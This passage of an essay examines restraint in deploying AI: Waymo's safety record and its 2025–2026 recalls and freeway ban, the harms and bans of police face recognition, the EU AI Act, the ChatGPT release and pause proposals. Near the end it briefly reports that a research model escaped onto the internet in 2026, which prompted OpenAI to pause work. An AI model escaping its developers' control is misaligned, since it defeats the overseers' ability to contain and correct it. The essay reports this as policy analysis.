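Streetsblog USA (2026) called the average driver a "way too low" bar for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not make a car "safe", but the average is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace the drivers a city has.

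### Construction zones and school buses

Waymo's cars still make the kind of mistake the critics described. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the new software was installed. Waymo had reported no collisions.

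Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return in July. Three cars then entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, where nobody was hurt, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

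Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. Later that month it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Human drivers know what traffic cones and workers in orange vests mean. The crash comparisons don't measure this weakness, since the human figures in both leave out freeways.

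### Did caution make the cars safe?

Waymo expanded slowly and has a good record, but the slow expansion may not be the reason. Cruise is a counterexample, since it had permits from the same agencies and drove in the same city. Nobody can know how Waymo would have done if it had opened everywhere at once, and it may have had better engineers or an owner willing to pay for years of losses.

Still, expanding in stages seems to have given Waymo years of driving in fairly easy conditions before it took on harder ones. Teoh and colleagues note that studies from 2017 and 2024 found crash rates 64% and 55% lower than human drivers', so the advantage has lasted as the territory has grown. Staging also seems to have limited the consequences of failure. When the cars could not handle freeway construction, the DMV withdrew permission for freeways and left the rest of the service running. But officials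 could do this only because they knew what had gone wrong, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in full.

The later development of self-driving cars fits poorly with Broussard's preference for cars that help a human driver. Today's partial automation requires the driver to watch the road, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that drivers tire of supervising and trust the system too much. Waymo removed the driver and limited the roads its cars drive on.

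Her case for public transport has held up better. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a city that wants less traffic may still do better with buses.

### The cost of waiting

Keeping a machine off the road also injures people if it is safer than the drivers it would replace. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) cites the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of Waymo's data as part of a case for treating the cars as a public health breakthrough. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety offices similarly complained that people expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" how many people human drivers kill.

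Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious crashes a year's delay in deployment would cause. In March, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If people had driven those miles, they would have had about 42 more crashes with a serious injury or death. But people would not have driven all of them. If half are driven with the car empty and replace no human driving, a year's delay would lead to about 20 more serious crashes. Taxi drivers also drive empty some of the time, so the true figure is probably between 20 and 42.

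In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because they assumed that cars improve faster once they are in use. But a single badly handled crash can end a whole programme, as it did at Cruise, and if the public loses patience with driverless cars, it will not get the later, safer ones.

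Delay does the most harm where a machine already does better than people. In 2018, nobody could have known whether Waymo's cars did. Estimating the harm of delay also requires a count of the harms people cause without the machine, and police forces have rarely had such a count for face recognition.

### How face recognition goes wrong

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are close enough. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a police search compares a suspect's picture with every face in a database, so there are many more chances for error. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search of the 49 million photographs available to police in Michigan would then produce about 49 false matches, and no correct one if the culprit isn't in the database.

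The errors are more common for some groups than for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs on the simpler task of telling whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 recognition programs in 2019 and found that many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate had much smaller gaps.

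In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. A facial recognition program had matched a blurred security picture to his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo lineup. He spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, often without checking basic evidence such as an alibi. Williams's case involved both a technical fault and overtrust, since the program matched the wrong man and the police treated its lead as an identification.

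### Bans and reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to make it the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. The ordinance said that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring". Better software reduces the injustice of false matches but makes the monitoring more effective.

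In 2018, the law scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a complete ban on facial recognition, which they considered a perfect tool for oppression. Their argument does not depend on AI being unreliable, since a camera network that never made a mistake could list everyone who attended a protest.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their face recognition businesses. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using the technology a year earlier. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police use of its program for a year, and later indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a national law regulated it.

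Much of this restraint has since weakened. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but allowed police to use it again in 2022, during a rise in violent crime. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a law that requires a program to score at least 98% in NIST's tests. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British government. In San Francisco, according to the Washington Post, officers got around the ban at least five times by asking other police forces to run searches for them.

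By then, the arguments from error no longer fully applied. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the *Gender Shades* programs, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21–35% to 1.5–17%. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, while helping officers make 962 arrests. A ban would have prevented some of those arrests, though police would have caught some of the suspects anyway. Results also depend heavily on settings. Government tests published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the program for searching Britain's police database gave false matches for 5.5% of Black subjects and 0.04% of white ones.

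### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several AI practices, including emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based purely on a profile of their personality.

The EU's AI Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but with large exceptions. Police can use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one. Using face recognition on recorded footage is legal under the Act but classified as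 high-risk.

The preamble to the EU AI Act objects to emotion recognition partly because the science is doubtful and the results are unreliable, since people express the same feeling in different ways. For live face recognition, it mentions biased errors but puts more weight on intrusion and the feeling of constant surveillance. The ban on emotion recognition therefore follows from the critics' diagnosis that AI is unreliable, while the main objections to live face recognition would apply even if the software made no errors.

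Elsewhere, governments expanded their use of face recognition in 2026. In January the British government announced plans to increase its police vans with live face recognition from ten to fifty. In the United States, Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that month that federal immigration agents had used a phone app called Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. The news site 404 Media reported that the app had given two different wrong names for one woman. According to Representative Bennie Thompson, immigration officials had said that agents could treat a match as definitive even if the person produced a birth certificate. Such guidance permits the overtrust that the critics feared.

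### Chatbots and the pause letter

None of the four kinds of restraint held back chatbots. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 to see whether people misused it. But it released ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022, and by common estimates the chatbot had 100 million users within two months. Microsoft and Google rushed to release competing chatbots.

Waymo can keep its cars off icy roads, but a general chatbot has no defined operating area, and people ask it about law, medicine and their marriages in the same window. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI defended its releases by arguing that gradual public use teaches a company and society about faults that no laboratory would find. The argument has some merit. A wrong answer usually does less damage than a car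 crash, and the user can often check it. Even the best models still sometimes invent facts, so waiting until they stopped would have kept chatbots from everyone who has used them well. But most of the people whose use gave OpenAI its evidence did not understand that they were taking part in a test.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed it and told Reuters that it "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Domingos instead wanted the machines made smarter, as he had since 2015.

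The letter's proposed pause fits the critics' diagnosis badly. It would have left GPT-4 in public use despite its faults, and stopped work on successors that might have been more reliable. Gebru and three other researchers complained that the letter focused on hypothetical powerful minds and neglected harms that existing systems were already causing. The pause fits Marcus's worries about institutions better, because it would have given governments time to write rules, but no major laboratory stopped.

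### The pauses of 2026

Three years later, OpenAI did stop some work, but because it was worried about controlling capable models, not because its models made mistakes such as confusing a pig's pen with a writing instrument. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. It halted a longer list of work in September, after a research model escaped onto the internet.

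The bill from Sanders and Casar, which Marcus opposed, is another proposed pause. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

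A permanent ban makes more sense for this danger than for unreliability, because improving the machine doesn't remove the danger and may make it worse. But the newer restraint does little about unreliability. OpenAI's September pause did not affect whether hospitals, courts or police forces were relying on programs that didn't work.
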